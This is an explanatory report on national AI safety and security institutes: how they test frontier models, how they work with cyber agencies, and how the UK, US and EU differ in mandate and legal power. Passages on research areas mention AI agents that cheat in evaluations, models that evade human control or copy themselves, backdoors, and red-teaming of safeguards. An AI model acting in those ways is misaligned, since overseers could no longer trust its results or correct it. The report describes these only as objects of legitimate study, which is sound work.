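# National AI Safety Institutes: What They Are For, How They Work with Cybersecurity Agencies, and How They Differ by Country

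## What AI safety institutes are and how they came about

A national AI safety institute is a government-backed body that tests advanced AI systems, studies their risks and helps develop the methods others use to evaluate them. The United Kingdom and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, and around ten governments now have one or a similar body. All are usually called institutes, though their official titles vary and some have changed. The British body replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name in 2025, and the American one has changed its name twice.

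### Frontier models, evaluations and safeguards

AI safety institutes mainly work on frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability at the time. The companies that train them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are known as developers. The standard rises as models improve, so a frontier model from 2023 would fall far short of it now. The UK government's founding paper for its institute, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), calls the term "frontier" contested. It also places systems built for a single task within the institute's scope if they have a high potential for harm.

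An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it tends to behave, or how well its safeguards work. Some evaluations work like a set of exam questions. In July 2026 the British and American institutes jointly assessed Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) includes the model's scores on ExploitBench, a benchmark in which testers give the model a software flaw and count how often it turns the flaw into a complete working attack.

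Other evaluations put the model inside a cyber range, which is a simulated computer network, and have it try to break in. Zero Energy, the hardest range the UK institute (AISI) has built so far, has strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), those two OpenAI models solved it in every completed run, while OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

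Safeguards are measures a developer adds to stop people from misusing a model, such as training it to refuse certain requests or filtering its inputs and outputs. The UK institute ran the Zero Energy test with the models' cyber safeguards switched off, so the result measures what the models are capable of. Members of the public using the released versions might get less help, but it would take a different evaluation to measure how much less. The International AI Safety Report, a review that governments commissioned after the 2023 summit, found that safeguards had improved but remained fragile against sophisticated attacks, according to the Australian government's summary of the report's *Second key update*.

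These evaluations do not certify that a model is safe. Ministers wrote in 2023 that the UK institute would not designate any system as safe and would not be responsible for decisions to release one. Part of their reason was that testers may fail to find the upper limit of what a model can do.

### How an institute differs from its neighbours

AI safety institutes are easy to confuse with several other public bodies that have an interest in frontier models, such as cybersecurity agencies. For example, after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding flaws in software, in April 2026, New Zealand's cyber agency explained the news to the public in *A new frontier in artificial intelligence*. Anthropic said the model could identify "zero-day" flaws, which the software's makers do not yet know about, and turn them into working attacks. The agency added that the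 model had already found thousands of serious ones.

Institutes respond to such news by testing the model. The UK institute, AISI, gave Mythos Preview two kinds of task: capture-the-flag challenges, which are short puzzles where the model must break into a system to retrieve a hidden piece of data, and simulated attacks that take many steps. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports continued improvement on the puzzles and a significant jump on the simulated attacks. Mythos Preview also finished "The Last Ones", which no earlier model had done. In this exercise, the model attacks a simulated company network that is small and has weak defences.

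After publishing its findings, the institute could do little more. It could not order Anthropic to hold the model back. It also has no general right to examine models before release, known as pre-deployment access, and depends on developers to grant it. Its website describes it as a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so it answers to a minister.

Unlike an institute, a regulator has legal power to demand information, order changes or impose penalties. It answers to the law that gave it those powers and to the courts that interpret that law. The leading example in AI is the European Union's AI Office, which can request information from the companies that provide models and apply sanctions to enforce the EU's AI Act (Variengien and Martinet, 2024, *AI Safety Institutes*). If a model like Mythos Preview were on the European market, the office could require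 its developer to hand over documents that the developer would rather keep. The office also has a safety unit with much the same testing role as an institute, so people count the office as both a regulator and Europe's institute.

The cyber agency is the national authority for cybersecurity, which is the NCSC in Britain, CISA in the United States and ANSSI in France. It focuses on the networks that attackers will target, and it responds to new models mostly with warnings and advice. Wired-Gov's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* (2026) describes the British response to Mythos Preview. Ministers wrote to business leaders, the government cited the institute's analysis, and Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, published a separate letter in the *Financial Times* urging organisations to raise their security baselines. New Zealand's agency gave blunter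 advice in *Frontier AI*, telling organisations to assume that attackers will get in, to take systems off the open internet where they can, and to have a plan for when a breach happens.

On 1 December 2026, the UK institute published its Zero Energy result, and the cyber agency again followed with a warning, Peter Haigh's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). The agency urged organisations to review their risk assessments, as Zorz (2026) reported in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*.

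The NCSC is part of GCHQ, Britain's signals-intelligence agency, so its reporting line differs from the institute's. In BCS's interview *Securing the age of AI*, GCHQ said the institute is largely responsible for AI safety testing. The NCSC contributes where its role as the technical authority for cybersecurity overlaps with the study of what models can do. This overlap is large in practice, and the institute consulted the NCSC when building its harder cyber ranges.

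A computer emergency response team (CERT, or CSIRT in some countries) handles individual incidents and software flaws. It receives reports, warns the people affected and coordinates the response. A CERT cares less about which AI model found a flaw than about who can fix it. If it received thousands of new flaws, its staff would report each one privately to whoever maintains the software and publish the details once a fix exists. This is called coordinated vulnerability disclosure. A CERT answers to the organisation that hosts it, which is often the cyber agency. In Britain, the NCSC itself takes incident reports from the public.

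Standards bodies would probably be the slowest to respond to news of a model like Mythos Preview. Organisations such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) adopt technical standards, which are specifications their members agree on through a formal process. They answer to those members and cannot compel anyone to follow a standard, although a law or contract may make it binding. In time, a committee might specify how to measure a model's hacking ability, so that two laboratories testing the same model get comparable numbers. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) attributes the slowness of standard-setting to the need for an inclusive and transparent process, and suggests that institutes could help by supplying expertise and money.

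The US centre is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government measurement agency. Despite its name, NIST mostly publishes guidance on its own authority. Its 2023 AI Risk Management Framework, for example, is guidance and did not go through the process for making a technical standard.

### From Bletchley to Seoul

The first institute grew out of a British task force. In April 2023 the UK government announced a Foundation Model Taskforce, with an initial £100 million, to focus government work on the most advanced models. The government renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce in September. In November, when Britain hosted the first global AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, the Taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, with a mission to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from sudden advances in AI.

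Ministers gave two main reasons for wanting such a body. First, most evaluations of the leading models took place inside the companies that made them, without a common standard, and outsiders could not check the results. Second, some tests concern national security and require very sensitive knowledge, which ministers believed only governments could provide.

The United States announced its institute on 1 November, the first day of the summit, according to the standards organisation ANSI's *NIST Issues Call for Participants in New AI Safety Consortium* (2023). Britain launched its own the next day, in *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*. The British institute gave a permanent home to a research team already working inside a ministry. The U.S. government gave the job to NIST, in the same week as President Biden's executive order on AI, and the institute's tasks reflected that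 choice. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023) lists evaluating the most advanced models as a particular aim, along with developing standards for safety, security and testing, developing standards for authenticating AI-generated content, and providing test environments for researchers. The British government promised to maintain the Taskforce's 2024–25 level of funding every year until the end of the decade, if the need continued, while the American institute had $10 million and about a dozen staff in 2024.

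Japan set up an institute in February 2024. In May, at a second summit in Seoul, the leaders of Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union signed the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024). The UK government's press release was titled *Global leaders agree to launch first international network of AI Safety Institutes*, which is slightly stronger than what the leaders had signed. In the statement, they express a "shared ambition to develop" a network and list steps they "may" take towards it, such as sharing information about models and creating evaluations together.

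The leaders also left open what kind of body each country should have. In the wider Seoul Declaration, published by the office of the Prime Minister of Canada, they supported "AI safety institutes, research programmes and/or other relevant institutions including supervisory bodies". That wording covers regulators as well as laboratories. Governments used this flexibility, and Singapore gave the role to an existing research centre that same month. Canada and South Korea opened institutes in November 2024, France and India announced theirs in January 2025, and Australia followed late in 2025.

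### The first wave

Araujo, Fort and Guest made the best-known attempt to classify these bodies in an October 2024 study. They called it a simplified snapshot, so it is best read as a description of how the institutes began. They counted seven jurisdictions with an institute or something like one, and named three of them, the UK, the US and Japan, the "first wave".

The three first-wave institutes were all part of government, but none had regulatory powers. They focused on the safety of advanced AI and left the rest of AI policy to other departments. Each had technical specialists at its core, and the British and American institutes had hired some of the field's leading researchers, including Geoffrey Irving in London and Paul Christiano in Washington.

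Araujo and colleagues found three core functions in this group:

- **Research** meant mostly practical and experimental work on how to test models and make them safer, along with grants and partnerships to build up the field.
- **Standards** covered guidelines and protocols meant to change what companies and governments do.
- **Cooperation** covered dealings with industry, academia and other governments, including the summits and the international scientific report.

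Evaluations were part of all three. An institute does research to design them, they inform standards, and their results give governments concrete findings to exchange.

The scheme fits some members better than others. The Japanese institute had announced that it would do no research and development of its own and planned to draw on other institutes' tests. The UK institute left standard-setting to a separate hub under the Alan Turing Institute. Only the UK institute had published substantial evaluation results by then. The first-wave institutes were alike more in their origin in the Bletchley summit and their lack of legal powers than in the work they did.

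Legal power was also the clearest difference between the EU and the others. Araujo and colleagues wrote that the AI Office emerged alongside the first wave but was a different kind of institution, because it regulates the whole European AI market. To them, Singapore and Canada looked similar to the first wave, but too little information was public to be sure. France gave innovation more weight, and they suggested it might be the start of a second wave that would appeal to developing countries. They left out a Chinese AI safety network, in which they saw little government involvement.

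### Who should test, and with what powers

Araujo and colleagues thought that most institutes were right not to take on a regulatory role. Without powers to punish, an institute can stay small and quick, avoid political fights and keep good relations with developers. It may still have some leverage, since a company that refuses government testing risks a government response, which could be a law. But they also gave the argument that an agency with both experts and authority might write more technically sound rules. Some critics feared that officials who depend on companies for access would be lenient with them, and that a comfortable voluntary arrangement would reduce support for binding rules.

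Variengien and Martinet focus on what testers need. A thorough evaluation may require deeper access to a model than customers normally have. The AI Office has legal guarantees of comprehensive access, while institutes elsewhere often have to ask for it.

Governments have not settled who should test frontier models for the state, or with what powers. Britain and the United States began with civilian testers who work by agreement with developers. The European Union put testing inside a regulator. Japan's institute started mainly as a coordinator, collecting methods from abroad and helping domestic industry use them. Governments could also give the task to their security agencies, and the British founding paper already contained the premise for doing so. If the most serious tests require secret knowledge, the agencies that hold that knowledge have a strong claim to run them.

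## Civilian testing by agreement with developers: the United Kingdom and the United States

The British and American institutes test frontier models only by agreement with developers. Parliament and Congress have not given them the power to compel testing, and there is a serious argument for withholding it.

### Why a tester might be better off without powers

A testing body that cannot punish developers should learn more from them than one that can. Testers of an unreleased model want a version with the safeguards switched off, and they want the developer's engineers to explain how those safeguards work. Suppose they find that an hour of persistent prompting gets the model to explain how to culture a dangerous pathogen. The developer can then fix the problem before release. But if the testers can fine the developer, the finding is also evidence against it. The developer's lawyers will then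 want to decide what the testers see, and the developer will hand over little more than the law requires.

The British record fits this reasoning. DSIT (2026), the science and technology ministry that then housed the AI Security Institute, reported in its 2025–26 accounts that the institute had access agreements with the major frontier developers and had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models. The institute also claims "privileged access" to the way companies develop their models, a kind of access that would be hard to define in a statute. Developers seem to like the arrangement. DSIT's 2025 press release on renaming the institute included a promise from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to keep working closely with it. OpenAI has asked American policymakers to give the US centre more money and support, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*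 (2026), an Associated Press story.

A sceptic could take that enthusiasm as evidence against the arrangement, since any company would prefer an examiner that cannot fail it. Developers have also shared a good deal with a body that has no power over them, but nobody knows whether they would have shared less if it had such power, because there is no comparable case.

The main objection is that developers can withdraw access they grant voluntarily. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, think the UK institute has been highly effective but warn that it can no longer take its access for granted. Only legislation could replace the goodwill it relies on. They cite September 2026, when the White House reportedly asked developers to withhold new models from British testers, who regained access after 17 days.

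Fast hiring is another argument for this approach. The UK institute's founders designed it to work "like a startup in the government", and it now has more than 100 technical staff. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit it with attracting top technical talent to government for less than the private sector pays. A regulator might find this harder because it needs lawyers and case-handlers as well as scientists, and researchers who hope to return to industry may not want to spend two years as inspectors.

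The American example counts against this, because the US centre has no more power than the British institute, yet it is far smaller and has struggled to keep a director. Recruitment seems to depend more on money and political backing than on the absence of powers. Fast hiring also draws on a small pool of people, many of whom have worked for the companies they will examine. Jade Leung, the UK institute's chief technology officer until September 2026, previously led the governance team at OpenAI. People with that background know where to look for problems, but they may find it harder to be tough on former colleagues.

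Test methods can also change faster than law. In July 2026 the UK institute warned that the cyber risk a test finds depends on how much computing the testers pay for, as MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) reported. With a bigger budget, a model can make more attempts and work on each for longer, so a low-budget test can make it look less capable than it is. If Parliament had written a testing procedure with a fixed budget per test into law in 2024, officials would have had to follow it until Parliament amended it, whereas the institute could decide to spend more without waiting for Parliament.

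A law could, however, require developers to give access and leave the testing method to experts. Working without a statute makes it easy for scientists to change their tests, but also for a minister to change the institute. In June 2026 the House science committee advanced a bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that would put the US centre into law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Such a law can make a testing body more permanent without turning it into a regulator.

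All of this assumes that developers act on what the testers find. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to Parliament, Narayan (2026) described the UK institute's work as measuring what models can do and recommending ways to reduce the risks. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that the institute's tests before release have identified dozens of vulnerabilities. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* records that Anneliese Dodds, a Labour MP, objected in the Commons in May 2026 that the institute's testing had not prevented Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, from producing over 3 million sexualised images. She asked whether Britain should review its voluntary approach.

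Her example is awkward for the institute, though it partly concerns the institute's remit. The institute looks for serious security risks, so most sexualised images would fall outside its remit even with full legal access to every model. The minister had just described the voluntary arrangements as an addition to binding rules on illegal content.

Of these claims, only the one about sharing depends on the tester having no powers. A regulator could hire well if it paid well, and a carefully drafted law would leave the choice of testing methods open. The argument for voluntary testing therefore depends on whether developers tell a body without powers things they would withhold from a regulator, and whether they keep doing so when it becomes inconvenient.

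### Britain replaces "Safety" with "Security"

The UK's AI Safety Institute grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce in November 2023. In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced that it would become the AI Security Institute. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, he said the new name was closer to what most people would expect such a body to do. He said its staff were scientists and were not studying freedom of speech or deciding what counts as bias.

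Kyle gave Parliament the details later that month in a written statement, UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025). The main addition was a criminal misuse team, which would work with the Home Office on crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would also work more closely with the security side of government, including the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory, the Laboratory for AI Security Research and the NCSC. It would test models "wherever they come from, open or closed". Closed models are available only through the developer's service, while anyone can download and run an open one.

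The remit now explicitly excluded bias and free speech. This was something of a change, because the institute's role in the 2023 founding paper included assessing the societal impacts of advanced AI as well as its dangerous capabilities. Kyle presented it as no change, saying the new name reflected the priorities the team had "always focussed on". He said other parts of his department would deal with bias through the Fairness Innovation Challenge and work on AI assurance, which means checking that AI products are trustworthy.

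In his statement, Kyle still included the possibility that humans might lose control of AI systems, citing the International AI Safety Report's warning that risks may come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them. DSIT's 2025 notice seeking an outside research partner, *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities*, used the new name but still gave the institute's original purpose of minimising surprise from rapid advances in AI. The institute's research since then suggests that the renaming changed its public image and partners more than its scientific work.

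### From the technology department to the Cabinet Office

The institute's place in government changed in July 2026, when the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, broke up DSIT. *Antonia Romeo to lead new Office for the PM and Cabinet* (Markson, 2026) reported the plan on 21 July. The next day, the UK government's fact sheet *Machinery of Government changes* announced the institute's move to the Cabinet Office, the department that coordinates the rest of government. According to Computer Weekly, a minister told the House of Lords that the institute would belong to the new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, which combines the prime minister's staff with the core Cabinet Office teams. At the end of November, the institute's website still listed DSIT as its parent department.

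The move brings the institute closer to the prime minister, which may help it persuade other departments. The Cabinet Office took over the job of spreading AI through the civil service at the same time, so the institute now shares a department with that work. The government justified the whole transfer by the urgency of that job and gave no separate reason for moving the institute. Cavanaugh and Camilleri warn the institute against leading the use of AI in public services itself, since this would stretch its technical staff. Enthusiasm for a product could also make bad test results less welcome, but the institute faced that risk in DSIT as well.

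The institute's leadership has also changed. In June 2026 its website named Adam Beaumont, formerly chief AI officer at GCHQ, as interim director. By the end of November the directors were Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, who signed *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). Leung, who was also the prime minister's AI adviser, stepped back from both full-time jobs in September for personal reasons and became the institute's vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

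The government's 2025 Spending Review set aside £240 million for the institute, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. DSIT placed that sum in its research budget for the four years from 2026–27 to 2029–30, an average of £60 million a year. The institute's website gives a figure of £66 million per financial year. Both figures date from before the move. The institute also has priority access to more than £1.5 billion of public computing and can award over £15 million in grants to outside researchers.

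Job advertisements from the AI Security Institute in October 2026 give a rough idea of its teams. One works on cyber and autonomous systems and another on chemical and biological risks. A human influence team studies how AI could change people's views or reduce their independence. The side the institute calls "Solutions" includes an alignment team, which works on making models behave as their developers intend, and a red team, which attacks models' safeguards to find weaknesses.

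The institute lists several other research areas, including alignment and control. Alignment research aims to make a model reliable, while control research studies how people could still oversee the model and limit the damage if alignment has partly failed. Autonomy research covers whether models can carry out AI research by themselves, make copies of themselves or evade human control. The institute also studies societal resilience, meaning how well society copes as critical sectors adopt AI.

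### The United States rewrites its mandate

The American institute began in November 2023 inside NIST, part of the Commerce Department. It made its first formal agreements with developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, according to EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute*, a secondary source. These led to practical work, and NIST lists a joint test with the UK institute on a then-unreleased model.

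The American institute dropped "safety" from its name four months after the British one did. On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. MeriTalk quotes him complaining that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". Kyle had also raised free speech, but to reassure people that the British institute did not police it, whereas Lutnick was attacking the previous approach. He promised that the old standards would no longer limit innovators.

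He also made the US centre industry's main contact in government for testing and joint research, according to a report at the time by SSTI, an organisation that follows American innovation policy. The centre keeps this role under its present mandate, set out in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. It makes voluntary agreements with developers and outside evaluators, and helps industry write voluntary standards. It also leads the government's unclassified tests for national-security risks, with a focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks, biological threats and chemical weapons. Classified testing therefore falls to other agencies. The centre coordinates with several of them, including the defence, energy and homeland security departments and the intelligence agencies.

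Much of the remaining mandate is about foreign competition. The centre assesses how capable American and adversary systems are, how widely people are adopting foreign ones, and the state of international AI competition. It also looks for flaws in adversaries' systems, including backdoors, which are hidden ways to take control of a system or trigger harmful behaviour. In practice, China is the main concern, and NIST's list of the centre's work includes assessments of models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai.

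The voluntary agreements are hard to judge from outside. In a letter to Lutnick, Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, cited reports that the centre had removed documentation about its testing agreements with companies, and asked why. Without seeing the terms, the public cannot tell how much access a developer has promised or what the centre may publish.

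Another agreement, with the General Services Administration, which handles much of the federal government's purchasing, could give the centre some influence without regulatory power. NIST says the centre will support evaluations when the government buys AI for USAi, a federal AI platform. If test results affected which products agencies bought, developers would have a commercial reason to do well, although the government would have to be willing to reject a popular product.

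### A third name and an acting director

The US centre changed its name again in 2026, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" here is President Trump's preferred term for artificial intelligence, although researchers normally use "superintelligence" for AI that far exceeds human ability. Much of the centre's mandate reads as it did in 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI". Khanna's letter of 13 August still used the old name. NIST's *Super intelligence*, the agency's general page on AI since 2017, had its present title by 30 September.

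Directors have come and gone quickly. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, then replaced him within days with Chris Fall. Khanna wrote that officials had ousted Burns after four days and that many people blamed the administration's hostility to Anthropic. The department gave a milder account, reported in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026). It said it had picked Fall while Burns was still completing the paperwork to join, and an official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve. If Khanna's version is right, that hostility could also make recruitment harder, because most people with experience of building frontier models have worked for one of a few companies.

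Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Fall resigned in July, three months after taking over. The department told CyberScoop that Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, would serve as acting head. According to the Associated Press, he was still doing both jobs in early November, and officials had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office.

The centre still publishes some research, although the same story reported that it had stopped. Khanna had cited reports that the government blocked the centre from publishing assessments of models, and it may be holding back other results. But NIST's list includes an assessment of GLM-5.3, a Chinese model released the day after his letter. The list also includes a draft guide, written under the centre's new name, to measuring "uplift", meaning how much an AI system improves what a person can do. The draft is open for public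 comment until February 2027.

The Associated Press puts the centre's funding at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's. That ratio is consistent with the British figures of £60 million and £66 million, which are about $80 million and $88 million at $1.33 to the pound. NIST's description of the centre gives no budget to check the $10 million against, but the figure matches what the US institute had in 2024, which suggests that its funding has barely changed since. The UK institute warns that the most informative tests may be expensive, which would be a bigger problem for the US centre because it has less money.

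Staff numbers are harder to compare. The American institute had about a dozen people in 2024, and the Associated Press still calls it tiny and reports that staff have left. Longterm Wiki's *US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI)*, another secondary source, listed six technical teams in April 2026, including teams for cyber, chemical and biological risks and for AI agent security. The teams are probably small, given the institute's low budget.

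### What each mandate covers

Both bodies lack powers, and both focus on cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, where a single failure could do great harm. Their mandates differ more on other subjects.

| Subject | UK institute | US centre |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons | Core work | Core work, in unclassified tests |
| Fraud and child sexual abuse | Covered, with the Home Office | Not in the mandate |
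| Bias and discrimination | Outside the remit | Not in the mandate |
| Misinformation | Mainly the culture department's job, though the institute studies persuasion | Only as foreign influence through adversaries' models |
| Loss of control | Covered, through research on alignment, control and autonomy | Not named, though some guidance comes close |
| Foreign models | Tested like any others | A separate task, with attention to backdoors and competition |

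Neither body is responsible for bias, so both could test a model that treats job applicants differently by race without anyone checking for this. Kyle named the programmes that would handle bias in Britain, but the American mandate does not mention it.

In the July 2026 reorganisation, the British government gave the expanded culture department responsibility for misinformation, disinformation and online safety. The AI Security Institute still studies AI's ability to persuade people, and has published large experiments on how conversational AI does this. Its scientists can measure how persuasive a model is without ruling on which political claims are true, which fits Kyle's point that they are not politicians.

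The American approach depends more on where a model comes from. The present mandate omits the standards for authenticating AI-generated content that were in the institute's 2023 plan, but it includes "malign foreign influence" from adversaries' systems. It does not clearly cover an American model that spreads falsehoods at home. In its 2025 AI Action Plan, the administration also told the centre to test Chinese models for Communist Party talking points and censorship, and to publish the results as appropriate. Khanna complained that the centre had stopped publishing this part of its assessments.

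For anyone worried about advanced AI itself, the most important difference is in how the two countries treat loss of control. The UK institute has whole lines of research on it. *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced amendments to a cybersecurity bill that would help protect organisations from "loss-of-control" risks. The American focus on "demonstrable risks" fits less well with a danger that would be most serious in future systems. But the words "such as" leave the list of risks open, so the centre's staff can study parts of the problem without an instruction to study all of it. Their recent work includes research on AI agents that cheat in evaluations and guidance on handling incidents during training and testing.

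The US centre also represents American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of the country's technology, and works with NIST to secure American dominance of international standards. Kyle's account of the British institute includes no such diplomatic task, though he promised to share its research with allies. An ally that receives an American test result has to consider that the centre is also responsible for defending the companies it tests from foreign regulators.

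## Testing backed by law: the European Union, South Korea and China

The British and American institutes have to ask developers for access. In the European Union, South Korea and China, some part of the government can demand information from developers and penalise those who refuse. The three have little else in common. The EU's AI Office does both testing and enforcement, while South Korea divides them between an institute and a ministry. China's internet regulator registers models, and a separate association speaks to foreign institutes.

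### Why a tester might need legal power

Voluntary testing is likely to miss the companies that most need it. Suppose six developers are about to release similar models. Four have worked hard on their safeguards and invite the testers in, expecting good results. The other two have skimped on safeguards to launch early, and decline, citing trade secrets or a tight schedule. The institute then publishes four reassuring reports, which are each accurate but together make the market look safer than it is.

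Voluntary testing gives even a developer with mediocre safeguards a reason to let testers in if customers assume the worst of companies that refuse. But customers must also know who refused and care enough to go elsewhere. The EU's voluntary code of practice, which gives developers a way to show that they comply with the AI Act, suggests that they may not. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the code, X signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta did not sign. Meta's refusal was public and has not obviously hurt its business.

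In a purely voluntary system, the matter would end there. But the AI Act applies to Meta whether or not it signs the code. Companies outside the code can also expect more requests for information, and more detailed ones, according to Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

The other main argument for legal power is that without it, developers can ignore what testers find. If testers get past a model's safeguards in an hour and the developer launches anyway, an institute without powers can either publish the finding, which also alerts attackers, or keep quiet. A regulator could order the developer to fix the problem before launch. A rule that binds every developer would also be fairer to careful companies, because one that delays a launch by a month to repair its safeguards may otherwise lose customers to a rival that doesn't.

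Opponents doubt that a regulator can move fast enough or hire good enough testers. They also doubt that lawmakers can define in advance which activities the law should cover. The EU is the best place to look for evidence, because its AI Office has had its full powers since August 2026.

### What the AI Act requires of developers

The AI Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive. The act places its heaviest duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which roughly means that the models could do harm on a scale that affects the whole EU market. This risk is hard to measure directly, so the act uses training computation as a stand-in. If training a model took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations in total, the law presumes that the model has high-impact capabilities. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of exceeding that threshold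 or learning that it will, according to an overview by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk.

A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) per token (a fragment of text) of training data. A model with 200 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens would need 6 × (2 × 10^11) × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^25 operations, just over the threshold.

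The threshold is easy to apply but crude. Training methods keep improving, so a developer can get more capability from the same amount of computing, and a model below the threshold may eventually match the ones that worried lawmakers. To allow for errors, the act lets a developer argue that a model above the threshold poses no systemic risk, and it lets the Commission designate a smaller model as posing such a risk.

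Every developer that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever it is based, must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training data. Developers of open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless the models pose systemic risk. Developers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

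The AI Act covers a wider range of risks than the British or American mandates. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. The law therefore requires developers that want to sell in Europe to assess the risk of loss of control.

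These duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Developers of models released before the duties began have until August 2027 to comply, by which time many of those models will be obsolete. The EU has postponed its separate rules on high-risk uses of AI, such as recruitment, to December 2027, but this did not delay the rules for general-purpose models.

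### From a question to a fine

The Commission would normally start by questioning the company. It can demand the documentation that developers have to keep and any other information it needs, and it can fine the company for an incomplete or misleading answer.

If the answers are not enough, the AI Office can test the model itself. The official text, the European Commission's *Article 92*, allows an evaluation either to check compliance when the information gathered so far is insufficient or to investigate a systemic risk. The office must first consult the AI Board, where national governments are represented, and may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer before requesting access.

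An evaluation can also follow an alert from the Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts. A simple majority of the panel can send an alert, and the office must then decide within two weeks whether to use its powers. Companies that build products on a model can also complain to the office, and whistleblowers at developers can report to it through a confidential channel.

The rules on access are unusually strong. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted in July, allows the Commission to request a model's source code and its weights, the numbers the model learned in training. Testers may also get "all levels of access granted to employees". The Commission can set a minimum connection speed so that a developer cannot spoil the test by slowing the connection. It can also make the developer turn off logging, so that the developer cannot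 see the testers' questions and prepare the model for them next time.

CCIA Europe (2026), a trade association for technology companies, told the Commission that the draft needed significant improvements. The final version took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. Developers would probably not offer this much access voluntarily.

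If an evaluation raises serious concerns, the European Commission can require the developer to reduce the risk. Article 93 of the EU AI Act also allows the Commission to restrict sales of the model, or to have the developer withdraw or recall it. The developer can instead offer commitments, which the Commission can make legally binding. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, where companies often settle a case by promising to change their behaviour.

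The final step is a fine, which the European Commission's *Article 101* caps at 3% of the company's annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million cap applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, Christoph puts 3% at more than €9 billion. Refusing to give testers access to a model is one of the grounds for a fine.

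Before fining a company, the Commission must send it the preliminary findings, give it access to the documents behind them, and allow at least 21 days for a reply. These steps take time, which is a problem if a dangerous model is about to reach the public, so the July regulation allows interim measures. The Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and the developer appears to have broken the law.

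### Who does the testing

The AI Office has few people to do all this. In July 2026 a Commission official told Soares that it had 145 staff in six teams, including 38 in AI safety and 34 in regulation and compliance. The official did not say how many were technical, so the size of the safety team is the best available guide to that number. The team has probably not grown much this year. Before the new powers took effect, Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said that 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office work*.

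The UK institute's technical staff is more than twice the size of that team. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts for the AI Office, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. Christoph cites a report by Pour Demain, a Swiss think tank, which recommended having at least 160 people by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models alone.

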